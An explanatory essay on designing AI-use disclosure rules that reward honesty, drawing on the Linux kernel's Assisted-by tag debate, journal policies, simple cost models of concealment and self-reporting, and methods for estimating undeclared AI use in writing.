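# Designing AI-Use Disclosure Rules That Reward Honesty Instead of Driving Concealment

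## What an AI-use disclosure rule asks for, and why people hide AI use

An AI-use disclosure rule requires or asks people to state whether and how they used artificial intelligence in a piece of work. Institutions began writing these rules after ChatGPT's release in late 2022, when anyone could get fluent text or working code from a chatbot. The recipient of an essay, legal brief or program often cannot tell from the work itself how much of it a machine wrote, so the institution has to ask the person who made it.

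Academic journals have some of the more detailed rules. The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE), whose recommendations many medical journals follow, added a section on AI in January 2026, with separate parts for authors, peer reviewers and editors. The medical journal JAMA requires authors to include a specific description of their AI use in the acknowledgments, according to the rheumatology news site RheumNow. *When disclosure rules are not enough* (Mirończuk, 2026) notes that computer-science conferences' policies differ in what they require and how much they restrict. Lawyers have filed briefs with citations that an AI tool made up, and some judges now want lawyers to declare AI use in a filing.

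Employers and their clients handle AI disclosure through contracts. Cornelia Walther, a visiting scholar at the Wharton business school, describes consulting firms that put an "AI assistance" disclaimer in their deliverables and others that write disclosure into engagement letters. A boilerplate disclosure, which repeats the same wording on every document, satisfies the rule but gives the client no specific information about the work. China requires disclosure of AI-generated content in some contexts, and the European Union's AI Act sets transparency duties for certain applications. The US Copyright Office tells people who register a partly AI-generated text to claim the human-authored portions, according to guidance quoted in LPAR's *Corporate Linux* (2026).

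Software projects have had the most public argument about AI disclosure. The Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, is a useful case because its developers argue on an open mailing list. In 2026 the project formally allowed AI-assisted code on condition that contributors disclosed it, as Tom's Hardware reported in *Linux lays down the law on AI-generated code*. Contributors were to add a line beginning "Assisted-by" to each patch (a proposed change to the code). At first the line named the tool and the model version. Later contributors needed only to write "LLM", for large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots and coding assistants. By October the maintainers, who review and accept patches, had agreed to drop the tag.

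### What the reader does with a disclosure

In July 2026 the kernel developer Jeff Layton proposed dropping the tag and asked his colleagues what they intended to do with the information. Laurent Pinchart said he used it to decide how to review a patch and what priority to give it. Greg Kroah-Hartman (2026) replied that he did the same and had no interest in statistics. For both of them, disclosure shows a reviewer where to spend limited time.

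Disclosure is also a rather poor way to establish who answers for the work. The Linux kernel uses a signature for this. Its *AI Coding Assistants* documentation bars AI agents from adding the "Signed-off-by" line, with which a contributor certifies a patch, and makes the human who submits the patch fully responsible for it. That passage remains, although the section on the Assisted-by tag has been removed. Mirończuk makes a related point about scholarship. If an author writes "I used model X to suggest citations", an editor learns how the model was used but not whether the author can understand, justify and defend the paper's claims, a capacity Mirończuk calls authorial warrant. Disclosure may prompt an editor to ask about that capacity, but it cannot replace it.

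Disclosures can also be useful much later. If a serious defect turns up after two years, the project may want to know whether AI-written code caused it and where else similar code appears. LPAR complains that nobody can readily find this out without tags. The project would also need to locate AI-generated code it had already accepted if a court found that some of it infringed copyright. The Linux news site LWN describes developers' worry about a repeat of the lawsuits that the company SCO brought over Linux in the 2000s. Tracing such code requires a record that stays attached to the work. The maintainers currently suggest describing AI use in the cover letter, the message that introduces a set of patches, and leaving it out of the permanent change history. This helps reviewers assess the patches but is much less useful to someone looking for the source of a fault later.

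Finally, disclosures let an institution count how much AI people use. An earlier version of the Linux kernel documentation said the tag was meant to help track AI's changing role in development. In September 2026, Linus Torvalds, Linux's creator and project leader, half-jokingly blamed AI for an unusually large test release. *Torvalds blames AI for Linux 7.3-rc2, mostly in jest* (Constantin, 2026) pointed out that the kernel already had a tag that could show whether he was right. But the tag could do this only if people used it, and only about 10 percent of changes in that cycle carried it, while one maintainer guessed that some 90 percent of contributors used LLMs. The difference between estimated and declared use in the same body of work is the undeclared-use gap. When the gap is anywhere near that large, the number of tags mostly reflects how willing people are to disclose AI use.

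When only some contributors disclose honestly, the tags are still more useful for checking patches than for counting AI use, because each truthful tag helps a reviewer with the patch it is attached to. But the reviewer can't infer anything from a missing tag. David Hildenbrand (2026), another kernel developer, wrote that when he saw no tag he had no idea whether or how the contributor had used an LLM, and that when he did see one he still did not know how.

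### Three choices, and two ways for a rule to fail

A person who works under a disclosure rule can:

1. do the work without AI;
2. use AI and declare it;
3. use AI and not say so, which is concealment.

Besides the obvious failure of concealment, a disclosure rule can cause needless abstention, where someone gives up a tool that would have helped, and that nobody objects to, because declaring it is unpleasant. When an institution has good reason to want people to work without AI, abstention means the rule is working. Abstention is also harder to notice than concealment, because its only traces are work that took longer or was never done.

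According to Linux Stans in *Linux Kernel Quits Making Devs Admit AI Use. Linus Explains* (2026), Torvalds thought many contributors were ashamed to admit using AI tools and feared that a mandatory tag might scare people away from the tools altogether. If the 90 percent guess is even roughly right, though, the tag had not scared many people off, and concealment was by far the larger problem.

Many contributors did not know about the requirement, while others left the tag out on purpose, as Linuxiac reported in *Linus Torvalds Rejects AI Coding Bans as Linux Rethinks Disclosure Rules* (2026). Such confusion is common well beyond software. Sarah Newman of Harvard's metaLAB, who collects anonymous confessions about AI at conferences, told Boles (2026), in *Do you have a guilty AI secret?*, that "people don't know what the rules are". Readers can't tell whether a missing disclosure was deliberate,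 so both kinds count as concealment here. But they need different remedies, because a penalty can't deter someone who has never heard of the rule.

People who know the rule but stay quiet mostly seem to fear the consequences of disclosing. Some kernel contributors feared a backlash against LLM users. RheumNow reports that some medical authors feared biased reviews from editors. Walther adds that some employees fear looking less capable, and argues that silence is the rational choice for a purely self-interested person because audiences tend to rate the same work lower once they learn that AI made it.

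That fear matters more because concealing AI use often carries little risk. Vlastimil Babka, whose message Stoakes (2026) quotes in a July thread on simplifying the tag, said the kernel could not enforce its rule. He argued that a maintainer who sees every sign of an LLM in a patch can confront the contributor, but the contributor can deny it and there is no definite proof either way. The rule then penalises only those who disclose, "so obviously they won't". Some recipients also showed no interest in the disclosure. When Corbet (2026), who maintains the kernel's documentation, circulated the simplified tag, he mentioned that at least one maintainer was stripping the tags out of patches before applying them.

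### The costs on each side

Suppose an analyst at a consulting firm has a chatbot draft half of a client report, checks the draft carefully and hands it in. The firm allows this but requires a line at the front of every report that states what AI did.

The *disadvantage of honest disclosure* is whatever she loses by writing that line truthfully. Her manager may read the report more suspiciously or give her less credit for it at the end of the year, and the client may ask why it is paying the full rate. This can happen without anyone at the firm intending to punish her, but it happens only to people who tell the truth.

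The *penalty for concealment* is the formal sanction, such as a written warning, that she faces if she leaves the line out and the firm finds out. The *exposure loss* is the damage to her reputation beyond what honesty would have caused. A manager who would have thought slightly less of her for using a chatbot now wonders what else she has kept quiet, and goes back over last year's reports. The exposure loss excludes the manager's ordinary dislike of chatbots, which would have hurt her even if she had disclosed. Counting it again would make concealment look more dangerous than it is.

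Both of those losses depend on the *detection probability*, the chance that someone finds her undeclared use and can establish it. The word "establish" is important. If her manager suspects her, she denies it, and the matter ends there, then for the purposes of the formal penalty nobody has detected anything. (Suspicion alone may still cost her something, as it may cost a colleague who writes stiff prose and never touched a chatbot. The share of people who used no AI but whom the institution flags anyway is the *false accusation rate*.)

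So the analyst weighs the loss she would take for disclosing her AI use against the larger losses she would face if caught hiding it, which she probably won't be. Even if a firm threatens severe penalties, its staff may prefer to take that risk.

Newman's wooden box let people admit to AI use at almost no risk, because the slips carried no names. One person admitted to writing a book with AI and not disclosing it, and another to writing a speech with AI on a subject the writer knew nothing about. These are anecdotes from people who chose to take part, and an institution could not use them to check work because nobody can tie a slip to a particular piece. Still, people will apparently volunteer a good deal when they don't risk being punished for it.

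### Declaring an allowed use and confessing a forbidden one

On one slip in the box, someone admitted to "using AI to write official policy language without necessarily disclosing". Another person had used AI to cheat on an ethics training for AI research. The trainee's use of AI was itself wrong, whereas the policy writer's only fault may have been not disclosing it, and even that may not have been a fault if the office had no disclosure rule.

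Discussions of disclosure often conflate these two situations, partly because both can occur at one institution. At JAMA, an author may use AI within limits and must disclose it, but a peer reviewer must never put a manuscript into an external AI platform, because that breaks confidentiality. An author who declares AI use is therefore following the rule, while a reviewer who declares having pasted a manuscript into a chatbot is admitting to a breach. Software projects differ in the same way. Posch (2026), in *Linux Kernel Drops AI Tag Requirement, Uses Meta AI For Code Reviews*, writes that most open-source projects have banned or heavily curtailed LLM contributions. In a project with a ban, a contributor who added an "Assisted-by" line would be admitting to breaking the rules.

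The distinction determines which tools a rule's designer can use, because self-reporting, leniency and amnesties all apply only when someone has committed a breach. *Self-reporting* means telling an authority about one's own breach before the authority finds it. *Leniency* is a standing promise of a lower penalty for people who self-report. An *amnesty* is a limited period in which people can declare past breaches with little or no penalty.

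A promise of leniency can encourage people to disclose AI use that is itself a breach. Suppose the consulting firm forbids staff to put a certain client's confidential data into a chatbot, and the analyst has done it. Under a strict rule, she has good reason to say nothing. If the firm has promised that anyone who comes forward first will get a warning and keep their job, she has a reason to speak, and the firm can tell the client while there is still time to act. The promise weakens deterrence somewhat, since staff who expect forgiveness may be less careful with the data.

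If the firm allows AI and requires only a line at the front of the report disclosing its use, leniency gives an employee no extra reason to disclose when she hands in the report. She has not broken the rule yet, and an honest line carries no penalty that the firm could reduce. She hesitates because she worries about what her manager and the client will think, and a promise not to punish her doesn't change that. Leniency becomes relevant only after she has handed in a report without the line, because then she has broken the rule and may want a way to correct it. The firm could, for instance, give everyone until the end of March to add missing lines to last year's reports. She would avoid the written warning, but her manager and the client might still think less of her for using AI, and she would be embarrassed at having kept quiet for a year. Unless the firm had also addressed how managers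 and clients react to disclosure, she would face the same temptation with her next report.

Reading only the text of a rule can easily mislead people about which situation they are in. The kernel's written rules allowed AI-assisted patches. In the July thread, though, the developer Jori Koolstra said he tried to review fix-up patches from first-time contributors but did not bother with one that "reeks of AI", and Babka wanted maintainers to feel free to give low priority to whatever they took for LLM slop. Maintainers have decent reasons for this, since they are short of time and much of what they get is poor. But a newcomer who expects that treatment will see the tag as a confession that earns no leniency, whatever the documentation permits, because the sanction is informal and nobody has the authority to waive it.

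Vague rules have a similar effect. Walther asks at what point disclosure becomes necessary when a graphic designer generates first concepts with AI and then reworks them extensively by hand. If the designer is also unsure whether the client permits AI at all, disclosing its use could either comply with the rules or admit to breaking them, so a cautious person will not volunteer the information.

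## Working out when honesty pays

The consulting analyst whose chatbot drafted half a client report faces a certain loss if she discloses this and an uncertain one if she conceals it. To compare the two, we can write D for the loss from honest disclosure, F for the penalty for concealment and R for the loss from exposure, all measured in days of her pay, and q for the probability of detection.

If she declares the chatbot, she loses D. If she leaves the line out, then with probability 1 − q nothing happens to her. With probability q the firm finds out, and she loses F and R. She also loses D, which R leaves out, because her manager and the client now know about the chatbot. Concealment therefore costs her q(D + F + R) on average, and honesty pays when

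D < q(D + F + R).

Subtracting qD from both sides and dividing by q turns this into the honesty condition:

F + R > D(1 − q)/q.

Suppose D is 10 days' pay. The losses that exposure adds must then exceed the following amounts.

| Detection probability q | (1 − q)/q | F + R must exceed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 10 |
| 0.2 | 4 | 40 |
| 0.05 | 19 | 190 |
| 0.01 | 99 | 990 |

If an analyst has an even chance of getting caught hiding her AI use, the added losses only need to match what honesty would have cost her. If the chance is one in a hundred, they must total nearly four years' pay. No firm can fine an analyst that much, and dismissal may cost her less than that if she can find another job within a few months.

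Halving D halves every figure in the last column. Doubling q has about the same effect when q is small. For example, raising it from 0.01 to 0.02 lowers the threshold from 990 to 490. So a firm that can't improve its detection can get the same effect by making disclosure half as painful.

At q = 0.05, F and R together must exceed 190, so the formal penalty F only has to cover what R does not. If a senior partner would lose 150 days' worth of reputation, a penalty of just over 40 is enough to keep them honest. Someone sending a first patch to a software project under a new name has almost no reputation to lose, so F has to supply nearly all of the 190.

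The condition treats a 5 percent chance of losing 200 as being as bad as a certain loss of 10. Many people would mind the gamble more, and for them honesty is the better choice at somewhat lower penalties than these. However, the analyst decides based on her own guess at q. If she has watched colleagues hide their chatbot use for two years without trouble, she will guess low, whatever the firm's true detection rate is.

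### When a harsher rule makes people give AI up

So far we have assumed that the analyst has already used the chatbot, but she could have chosen to work without it. Let B be what AI is worth to her on this report, again in days' pay. Her net gain over working unaided is B − D if she declares her use and B − q(D + F + R) if she conceals it.

Suppose q = 0.2 and D = 10, and B is 15 for the analyst but only 6 for a colleague whose reports need less drafting. With no penalty and no exposure loss, concealment has an expected cost of 2 for each of them, so both use AI and hide it. If the firm raises the penalty so that F + R exceeds 20, the colleague's expected cost of hiding AI use exceeds his benefit of 6. Declaring it would cost him 10, so he stops using AI. The analyst keeps hiding her use until F + R exceeds 40, and then she declares it.

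The firm therefore sees people stop using AI before it sees any new disclosures. In general, a person for whom B is smaller than D will never declare AI use, however harsh the penalty, and will give up AI once F + R exceeds B/q − D. If the firm is happy for its staff to use AI, it has simply lost the colleague's 6 days.

If the firm reduces D to 5, the colleague gains 1 by using AI openly. He then starts declaring his use when F + R passes 20, whereas with the higher D he stopped using AI at that point.

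### Creators who differ in how their audiences feel about AI

In these examples D was the same for everyone. In *When Is Self-Disclosure Optimal?*, Wu, Zhang and Mehra (2026) model a content platform such as YouTube, where D depends on the creator's audience. Some creators' viewers don't mind AI, while others' viewers strongly dislike it.

A piece made without AI has quality 1 and costs c to make. A piece made with AI has quality v, which can be above or below 1, and costs only δc, where δ is a fraction. Revenue is proportional to the quality viewers perceive, and the platform keeps a share r. When viewers see an AI label, they value the piece at fv instead of v. The factor f is spread evenly across creators from 0, for audiences that reject AI work entirely, to 1, for audiences that don't care. The platform's detector recognises AI work with probability β. If it catches an unlabelled AI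 piece, viewers apply a further trust discount k and the platform imposes a penalty p.

| Choice | What the creator expects to earn |
|---|---|
| No AI | (1 − r) − c |
| AI, concealed | (1 − r)[β(fkv − p) + (1 − β)v] − δc |
| AI, declared | (1 − r)fv − δc |

Comparing the last two rows gives the honesty condition again, with q = β, F = p, D = v(1 − f) and R = fv(1 − k). As f falls, D grows but R shrinks, because viewers who already give a labelled piece almost no value have little left to take away. The exposure loss therefore deters creators least when they have the most to lose by disclosing.

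Creators' choices depend on f. Those with the most hostile audiences avoid AI, because a label would ruin the piece and there is a fair chance of getting one, while those with the most tolerant audiences declare it. Any creators who conceal their use have audiences between these extremes. A higher penalty shrinks this middle group from both ends, as some of its members give up AI and others declare it.

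Wu and colleagues use β = 0.6, k = 0.8, r = 0.3 and c = 0.5 in their figures. Suppose also that AI halves the cost of a piece (δ = 0.5) and makes it 1.5 times as good as human work (v = 1.5). Their formulas then give the following split, where a penalty of 1 equals the full revenue from a human-made piece.

| Penalty p | No AI | Concealed | Declared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6% | 71% | 23% |
| 0.31 | 32% | 21% | 47% |
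| 0.44 | 43% | 0% | 57% |

A penalty of 0.44 ends concealment, but slightly more than half of the 71 percent of creators who had been hiding their AI use stop using AI, and the rest start disclosing it. Anyone who looked only at the fall in concealment would greatly overestimate how much honesty the penalty produced.

### The penalty a platform would choose

With a disclosure rule in force, the platform in this example earns most at a penalty of 0.31, which leaves a fifth of creators concealing their AI use. Some creators use AI only because it is cheaper, even though their audiences' dislike of AI means the piece brings in less than human work would. The platform gets no share of the cost saving, so it gains when the penalty pushes these creators back to human work. It loses when the penalty pushes creators from hiding AI use to declaring it, because every viewer then sees the label. At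 0.31, the gain from raising the penalty slightly further equals the loss.

Under Wu and colleagues' formula, the best penalty rises and then falls to zero as AI output gets better. With the numbers above and v allowed to vary, nobody conceals until v reaches about 0.84, so the platform needs no penalty. The best penalty then climbs to 0.31 at v = 1.3, stays level until v is about 1.88, and drops straight to zero. Wu and colleagues describe this as a progression from strict deterrence through partial screening to deregulation. The early penalties are strict in that they deter all concealment, but they can be small because people have little reason to conceal mediocre AI work. Once the penalty drops to zero, AI work is so good that the platform would rather have it unlabelled than push anyone into either of the alternatives.

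The platform can also drop the disclosure rule and label whatever its detector catches, with no penalty. It prefers mandatory disclosure only when AI's quality and its cost advantage are both in a middle range. In the example, this means v is between roughly 0.64 and 1.36. Nobody uses AI when v is below that range.

At v = 1.5, the platform would choose to have no rule. A rule with a penalty of 0.31 would cut the share of all pieces that are AI-made and unlabeled from 38 percent to 9 percent, while reducing the platform's revenue by about 2 percent. Creators would bear most of the cost, with their total earnings falling by 22 percent.

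In the model, mandatory disclosure always reduces the amount of unlabelled AI work, which is how it raises transparency, and always lowers creators' total earnings. Without the rule, an AI piece is labelled only if the detector catches it. Under the rule, a declared piece is always labelled, and a concealed piece risks a penalty as well as a label. Human-made work earns the same either way, so no creator can gain. In practice, creators who work without AI might well gain if viewers came to trust unlabelled work more, a possibility Wu and colleagues leave out. They also find that when AI work is better than human work, the rule lowers the overall quality of work on the platform because some creators stop using AI.

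### What carries over to an editor or an employer

The platform's choice of penalty is a poor guide for overseers because the platform profits from successful concealment. Viewers who don't know that AI made a piece value it in full, and the platform takes its share. Once AI work is good enough, a more accurate detector reduces the platform's profit. A journal editor or a judge has no such income, and their rules are meant to prevent undetected AI use. The creators' side of the model still applies to them, since the three payoffs and the sorting do not depend on the platform's goal. An overseer who faced the same creators, cared about labels and could accept the abstention would set the penalty at 0.44 rather than 0.31, and would certainly not drop it to zero because AI had improved.

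A more serious limitation is that Wu and colleagues assume β is above one half. This puts every case they consider in the top row of the threshold table or better, where F + R need not reach D. Yet they cite evidence that detectors often score below 80 percent and perform unevenly across languages and on paraphrased text. A detector's score also has to hold up when someone flatly denies using AI, which is the difficulty Babka saw in the kernel's rule. If β were 0.05 in the example, the penalty needed to end concealment would rise from 0.44 times to about 16 times the revenue of a human-made piece.

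They also hold β fixed. A person who expects a heavy penalty has more reason to reword the chatbot's text or delete the chat history, and either would lower q. The threshold for F would then rise as the overseer raised F.

The model's detector is equally accurate on work made with and without AI, so with β at 0.6 it wrongly flags 40 percent of human-made pieces. This does no harm in the model because wrongly flagged creators can appeal at no cost and always win. If appeals never worked, a creator who hid AI use would face the penalty with probability 0.6, and one who used no AI would face it with probability 0.4. Only the difference, a fifth of the penalty, would give creators a reason to do without AI.

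The risk of a false accusation can even lead people to make false disclosures. In the consulting firm example, D is 10 and q is 0.05. To be safe, the firm might set F + R at 400, about twice what the condition requires. Someone who never uses a chatbot but has a 3 percent chance of a false finding then expects to lose 0.03 × 410, or about 12 days' pay. Adding a line that says "AI-assisted" costs only 10, so that person is better off declaring AI use that never happened. If all the staff reason this way, every report will carry the same boilerplate disclosure.

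### Charging less for a confession

Raising F or q increases the expected penalty for staying silent. When someone has broken a rule, the authority can also reduce the penalty for admitting it, and economists of law enforcement have worked out how to do this without encouraging the offence. In *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*, Kaplow and Shavell (1994) consider people who can gain from an act that harms others. The authority checks some of them at random and fines those it catches. It also offers a smaller fine, with no check, to anyone who reports their own act.

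Suppose 300 people out of 1,000 commit the act. The authority checks one person in ten, at a cost of 50 a check, and fines offenders 200. An offender who keeps quiet expects to pay 20. If the authority charges self-reporters 20, or 19 to make the choice easy, all 300 come forward. Hardly anyone has a new reason to offend, because the act costs an offender about as much as before. The authority now has only 700 people left to sample, so it makes 70 checks instead of 100 and saves 1,500.

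In *Self-reporting and Market Structure*, Rablen and Samuel (2021) point out that Malik's 1993 article on pollution independently reached the same conclusion about cost. Harford (1987) had already modelled a firm that faces both a pollution limit and a duty to report, neither of which the regulator can enforce perfectly, in *Self-Reporting of Pollution and the Firm's Behavior under Imperfectly Enforceable Regulations*.

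Self-reporting has advantages beyond lower checking costs. Kaplow and Shavell show that people who dislike risk prefer a known fine to the gamble of staying quiet. They also show that an authority can threaten an expensive punishment, such as prison, and rarely have to carry it out. Dismissing a good analyst is similarly expensive for a consulting firm. Innes (1999), in *Remediation and self-reporting in optimal law enforcement*, adds that a firm that reports a spill always cleans it up, while one that keeps quiet does so only if the regulator catches it. For AI use, the equivalent of a clean-up might be checking a brief's citations before the judge relies on them, which is possible only if the lawyer discloses the use in time.

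Deterrence survives the discount only if the authority keeps checking as often as before, which it may not want to do. Kaplow and Shavell find that the best rate of checking can be higher or lower once people report themselves, and Rablen and Samuel show that compliance can fall even though society is better off overall. Also, if the scheme works perfectly, every guilty person confesses and the authority spends its whole budget checking the innocent. Kaplow and Shavell note that if its checks sometimes err, everyone it then punishes for staying silent is innocent. An official who realised this would be tempted to stop checking, and people would eventually have no reason to report.

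They also separate two kinds of error that a single accuracy figure combines. A missed violation lowers the expected penalty for silence, so the authority has to set a lower penalty for self-reporters. A false finding doesn't affect that penalty, because it falls on people with nothing to report, but it weakens the reason to obey the rule by raising the expected penalty for the innocent. Deterrence is proportional to one minus the sum of the two error rates. If both rates are 40 percent, one fifth of it remains, the same fraction as on Wu and colleagues' platform when appeals fail.

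People can also confess to less than they did. An author who had a chatbot write the discussion section of a paper might declare that it corrected the grammar. In a version of Kaplow and Shavell's model with several acts of differing harm, the authority should still check people who report a minor act, though less often than people who report nothing, and should not check those who report the worst act. If the full fine is 200 and the reduced fine is 20 for the worst act and 5 for a minor one, the authority should check 10 percent of people who report nothing, about 8 percent of those who report the minor act, and none of those who report the worst. If a disclosure rule stopped all questions as soon as an author ticked any box, every author would have a reason to tick the mildest one.

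All of this assumes that the authority sets the whole price of confessing. With AI use it sets only part. Take again the analyst who put a client's confidential data into a chatbot, and let L be the reduced penalty the firm offers her for owning up. If she owns up, she pays L and also loses at least D, because people now know what she did. Silence still costs q(D + F + R) on average, so she will confess only if

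L ≤ q(F + R) − (1 − q)D.

With q = 0.2, D = 10 and F + R = 100, the firm can set her penalty for disclosing as high as 12 and she will still disclose. If people's opinion of her did not matter, the penalty could be 20. With F + R at 30, the right-hand side is −2, so she would be better off saying nothing even if the firm forgave her completely. (Cartel authorities can push harder by giving the best terms to whichever firm confesses first, but that requires several offenders who might give each other away.) The right-hand side is positive only when F + R exceeds D(1 − q)/q, which is the original honesty condition. If staff are already better off hiding AI use, the firm can't change that by promising to forgive them. It has to make disclosure less damaging to them, improve its chance of finding out, or make exposure worse for them.

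## Measuring how much AI use goes undeclared

An institution can easily count how many people declare AI use. To measure how much use goes undeclared, it also has to estimate how many people used AI, either by studying the work itself or by asking people in a way that makes an honest answer safe. It's best to do this before writing a rule, to have a baseline for later results. Most of the evidence so far comes from academic publishing, where researchers have access to millions of dated texts.

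### Estimating AI use from word frequencies

Chatbots use some words much more often than people do. An editor learns nothing from a single "pivotal" in a paper, but when the word becomes several times as common across a whole field, chatbots are the likely cause. Gray (2025), in *Estimating the prevalence of LLM-assisted text in scholarly writing*, picked eight such words, including "crucial" and "noteworthy", and counted the articles that contained at least two of them. If that number had kept growing at its fastest pre-ChatGPT rate, it would have reached about 850,000 in 2024. The actual count was nearly 1.6 million, a surplus equal to 12 percent of all articles that year. The same test on "red", "blue" and "yellow" found no surplus, so a change in the database probably doesn't explain the result.

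A count like this misses papers in which the chatbot used none of the chosen words. Another method estimates the share of AI text by comparing a body of work with samples of known human and known AI writing. Suppose "crucial" appears in 1 percent of the sentences people write and 5 percent of those chatbots write. If it appears in 2 percent of a journal's sentences, the best guess is that AI wrote a quarter of them, because three parts human text to one part AI text would give that rate. In practice, the method fits many words at once. *Scientific exploration, collaboration and labor division in the large language model era* (Zheng, Hong and colleagues, 2026) reports that the error in earlier tests was below 3.5 percent.

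The result is a share of sentences, and *Return of the solo author* (2026) cautions that it doesn't show how many authors use AI. A result of one quarter could mean that every author had a chatbot write a quarter of their paper, or that a quarter of the authors had it write everything.

Newer estimates are much higher than Gray's. *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing* (2026) puts the share of open-access biomedical papers with excess AI vocabulary at 89 percent by the end of 2025. In astronomy, *More than half of recent astronomy papers are written with language-model assistance* (2026) finds traces of AI in 20 percent of papers from 2024, 54 percent from 2025 and 87 percent from the first half of 2026. Much of the difference comes from real growth in AI use, but these methods are also meant to count every paper with a trace of AI, whereas Gray's is deliberately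 cautious.

Word lists also go out of date. Gray reports that authors dropped some of the best-known chatbot words in spring 2024, just after researchers had publicised them. *What Changed in Engineering Writing After Generative AI Chat Assistants* (Cokyasar, 2026) tracked 31 words in engineering abstracts and found them about twice as common in 2025 as their earlier trend implied. But between the first and second halves of that year, "showcase" fell by 34 percent and "paradigm" rose by 78 percent. An institution that kept using an old list could mistake a change in vocabulary for a drop in AI use.

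### Checking a detector against old writing

A detector classifies documents one at a time, so it gives a share of documents. An institution can test one on work from before ChatGPT, where nearly every flag must be a mistake. Evanko and Di Natale, in *Quantifying and Assessing the Use of Generative AI by Authors and Reviewers*, did this at the American Association for Cancer Research, using 46,500 abstracts submitted to ten of its journals from 2021 to 2024. The detector flagged 40 of the 18,467 abstracts that arrived before the last quarter of 2022, a false positive rate of 0.22 percent. In 2024 it flagged 2,749 of 11,959, or 23 percent. At the old error rate, only about 26 of those flags would be wrong. (The rate may have risen since, if people who read a lot of chatbot prose have started to write like it.)

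Old writing contains hardly any AI text, so it can't show how much a detector misses. Articles that acknowledge AI help offer a hint. In *Rising Prevalence of Detected AI-Generated Text in Medical Literature*, Wolfrath, Patel and colleagues (2026) ran a commercial detector on 7,251 articles that JAMA Network Open published between January 2022 and March 2025. It flagged 195 (2.7 percent), and the monthly share reached 11.3 percent by the end of that period. Fifteen articles acknowledged AI help with the writing, and the detector flagged only six of them. The detector is meant to flag articles in which AI wrote more than a tenth of the text, so it may have correctly passed some of the other nine.

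An institution that knows both error rates can correct for them:

true share = (share flagged − false positive rate) / (share of AI texts caught − false positive rate).

In the months before ChatGPT became popular, the detector flagged between 0 and 2.2 percent of JAMA Network Open articles. If its false positive rate is 1 percent and it catches 40 percent of AI texts, the estimate for March 2025 rises from 11.3 percent to (11.3 − 1)/(40 − 1), or about 26 percent. Fifteen articles are far too few to estimate the 40 percent reliably, but the example shows that a detector with few false positives can still badly underestimate AI use.

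False positives matter most when few people use AI. With a constant false positive rate of 1 percent, more than 70 of the 195 flags would be mistakes, most of them in the earlier months. Only six of the flagged articles (3.1 percent) disclosed AI use, and that percentage would be somewhat higher without the mistaken flags.

### Asking people

Researchers can use surveys to find AI uses that leave no mark on the text, such as asking a chatbot for ideas, and to ask people whether they disclosed their AI use. In a 2025 Springer Nature survey that Gray cites, respondents had left around half of their AI use undisclosed, and among PhD students and early-career researchers the figure was over three quarters. But people who hide AI use from an editor may also hide it in a survey, even an anonymous one.

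Randomised response gives each respondent a way to deny having admitted anything. Suppose a consulting firm asks 600 employees whether they used AI on their last client report without saying so. Each of them first rolls a die in private. Someone who rolls a 1 must answer yes, someone who rolls a 2 must answer no, and everyone else answers truthfully. (*Experimental validation of specialized questioning techniques in conservation* describes the same arrangement for questions about illegal hunting.)

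If 220 people answer yes, the firm can estimate that about 100 of them rolled a 1. The other 120 come from the 400 or so people who had to tell the truth, so about 30 percent of the staff, or 180 people, concealed AI use. About 150 of those 180 answered yes, and the other 30 answered no because of their roll. An employee who said yes is therefore more likely than not to have concealed AI use, but the firm can't be sure about anyone.

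The die adds noise, so the margin of error on the 30 percent estimate is about 6 points either way, whereas 600 honest answers to a direct question would give less than 4. The firm would need about two and a half times as many respondents to get the same precision with the die.

The method also depends on people following the instructions. Suppose a third of the 180 distrust the die and say no whatever they roll. The number of yes answers falls to 170, and the estimate drops to 17.5 percent. If the same people had lied when asked directly, the firm would have got 20 percent. So randomised response can be less accurate than a direct question, unless it persuades more people to be honest.

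In tests, randomised response often hasn't produced more honest answers than direct questions. Höglinger and Jann (2018), in *More is not always better*, had about 6,500 online workers play dice games in which they could cheat to win a bonus, then asked whether they had cheated. In one game the software recorded every roll, so they could check each answer. Two versions of randomised response produced as much misreporting as direct questions. A third, the crosswise model, pairs a sensitive statement with a harmless one, such as "I was born in November or December", and asks only whether exactly one of them is true. Fewer cheaters denied cheating under this version, but more players who hadn't cheated appeared to admit to it.

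That undermines much of the earlier support for the crosswise model. *Can detailed instructions and comprehension checks increase the validity* lists studies in which the model gave higher figures than direct questions for plagiarism, tax evasion and other behaviour, and treats the higher figures as presumably more accurate. But people who don't understand the question and answer at random are equally likely to give either answer, so the formula counts about half of them as guilty. When the true figure is below 50 percent, confusion alone will raise the estimate.

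List experiments are easier to follow. Respondents see several statements and report only how many are true of them. Some get a list that also includes the sensitive statement, and the difference between the two groups' average counts estimates the share of people it applies to. If the average is 1.20 without the sensitive statement and 1.34 with it, the estimate is 14 percent.

Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*, compared a direct question with a list experiment on Prolific, a platform where people complete research studies for pay. When asked directly, 11.3 percent of workers said they had used AI to help with a study at least once. The estimate from the list experiment was 14.2 percent, which was not a statistically significant difference. The list experiment also had a wider margin of error, even though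 it used four times as many people.

They also obtained the chat histories of 408 weekly ChatGPT users on Prolific. Of these, 68.4 percent had used ChatGPT to help with a study at least once. In a follow-up survey, about 63 percent of respondents said they used ChatGPT weekly. If the 408 are typical of such users, at least 43 percent of the workers surveyed had used ChatGPT to help with a study, three times the list experiment's estimate. Part of the gap may be due to workers forgetting that they had used it, since the 408 had made more than 1,700 submissions each on average.

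The same histories showed AI help in only 1 percent of submissions. Declarations cover whether AI helped with a particular piece of work, which is very different from whether someone has ever used AI. An institution comparing a survey with its declarations should therefore ask about the respondent's most recent piece of work. Given how the more elaborate question formats have performed, a plain anonymous question is probably good enough.

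Randomisation doesn't have to rely on respondents following instructions about a die. *Reconciling Privacy with Provenance for Language Model Watermarks* (2026) applies randomised response to the detection of watermarks, which are hidden statistical patterns that a model leaves in its text. However, this method can count only text that carries a watermark.

### How many authors declare AI use

The largest comparison of AI use with disclosure is *Academic Journals' AI Policies Fail to Curb the Surge* (He and Bu, 2025; published in PNAS in early 2026). He and Bu searched the full text of 75,172 papers published since 2023 and found that 76, or about 0.1 percent, disclosed AI help with writing. The disclosure rate rose from 0.01 percent in early 2023 to 0.43 percent in the first quarter of 2025. They estimate that in that quarter about 40 papers showed signs of AI use for every one that disclosed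 it.

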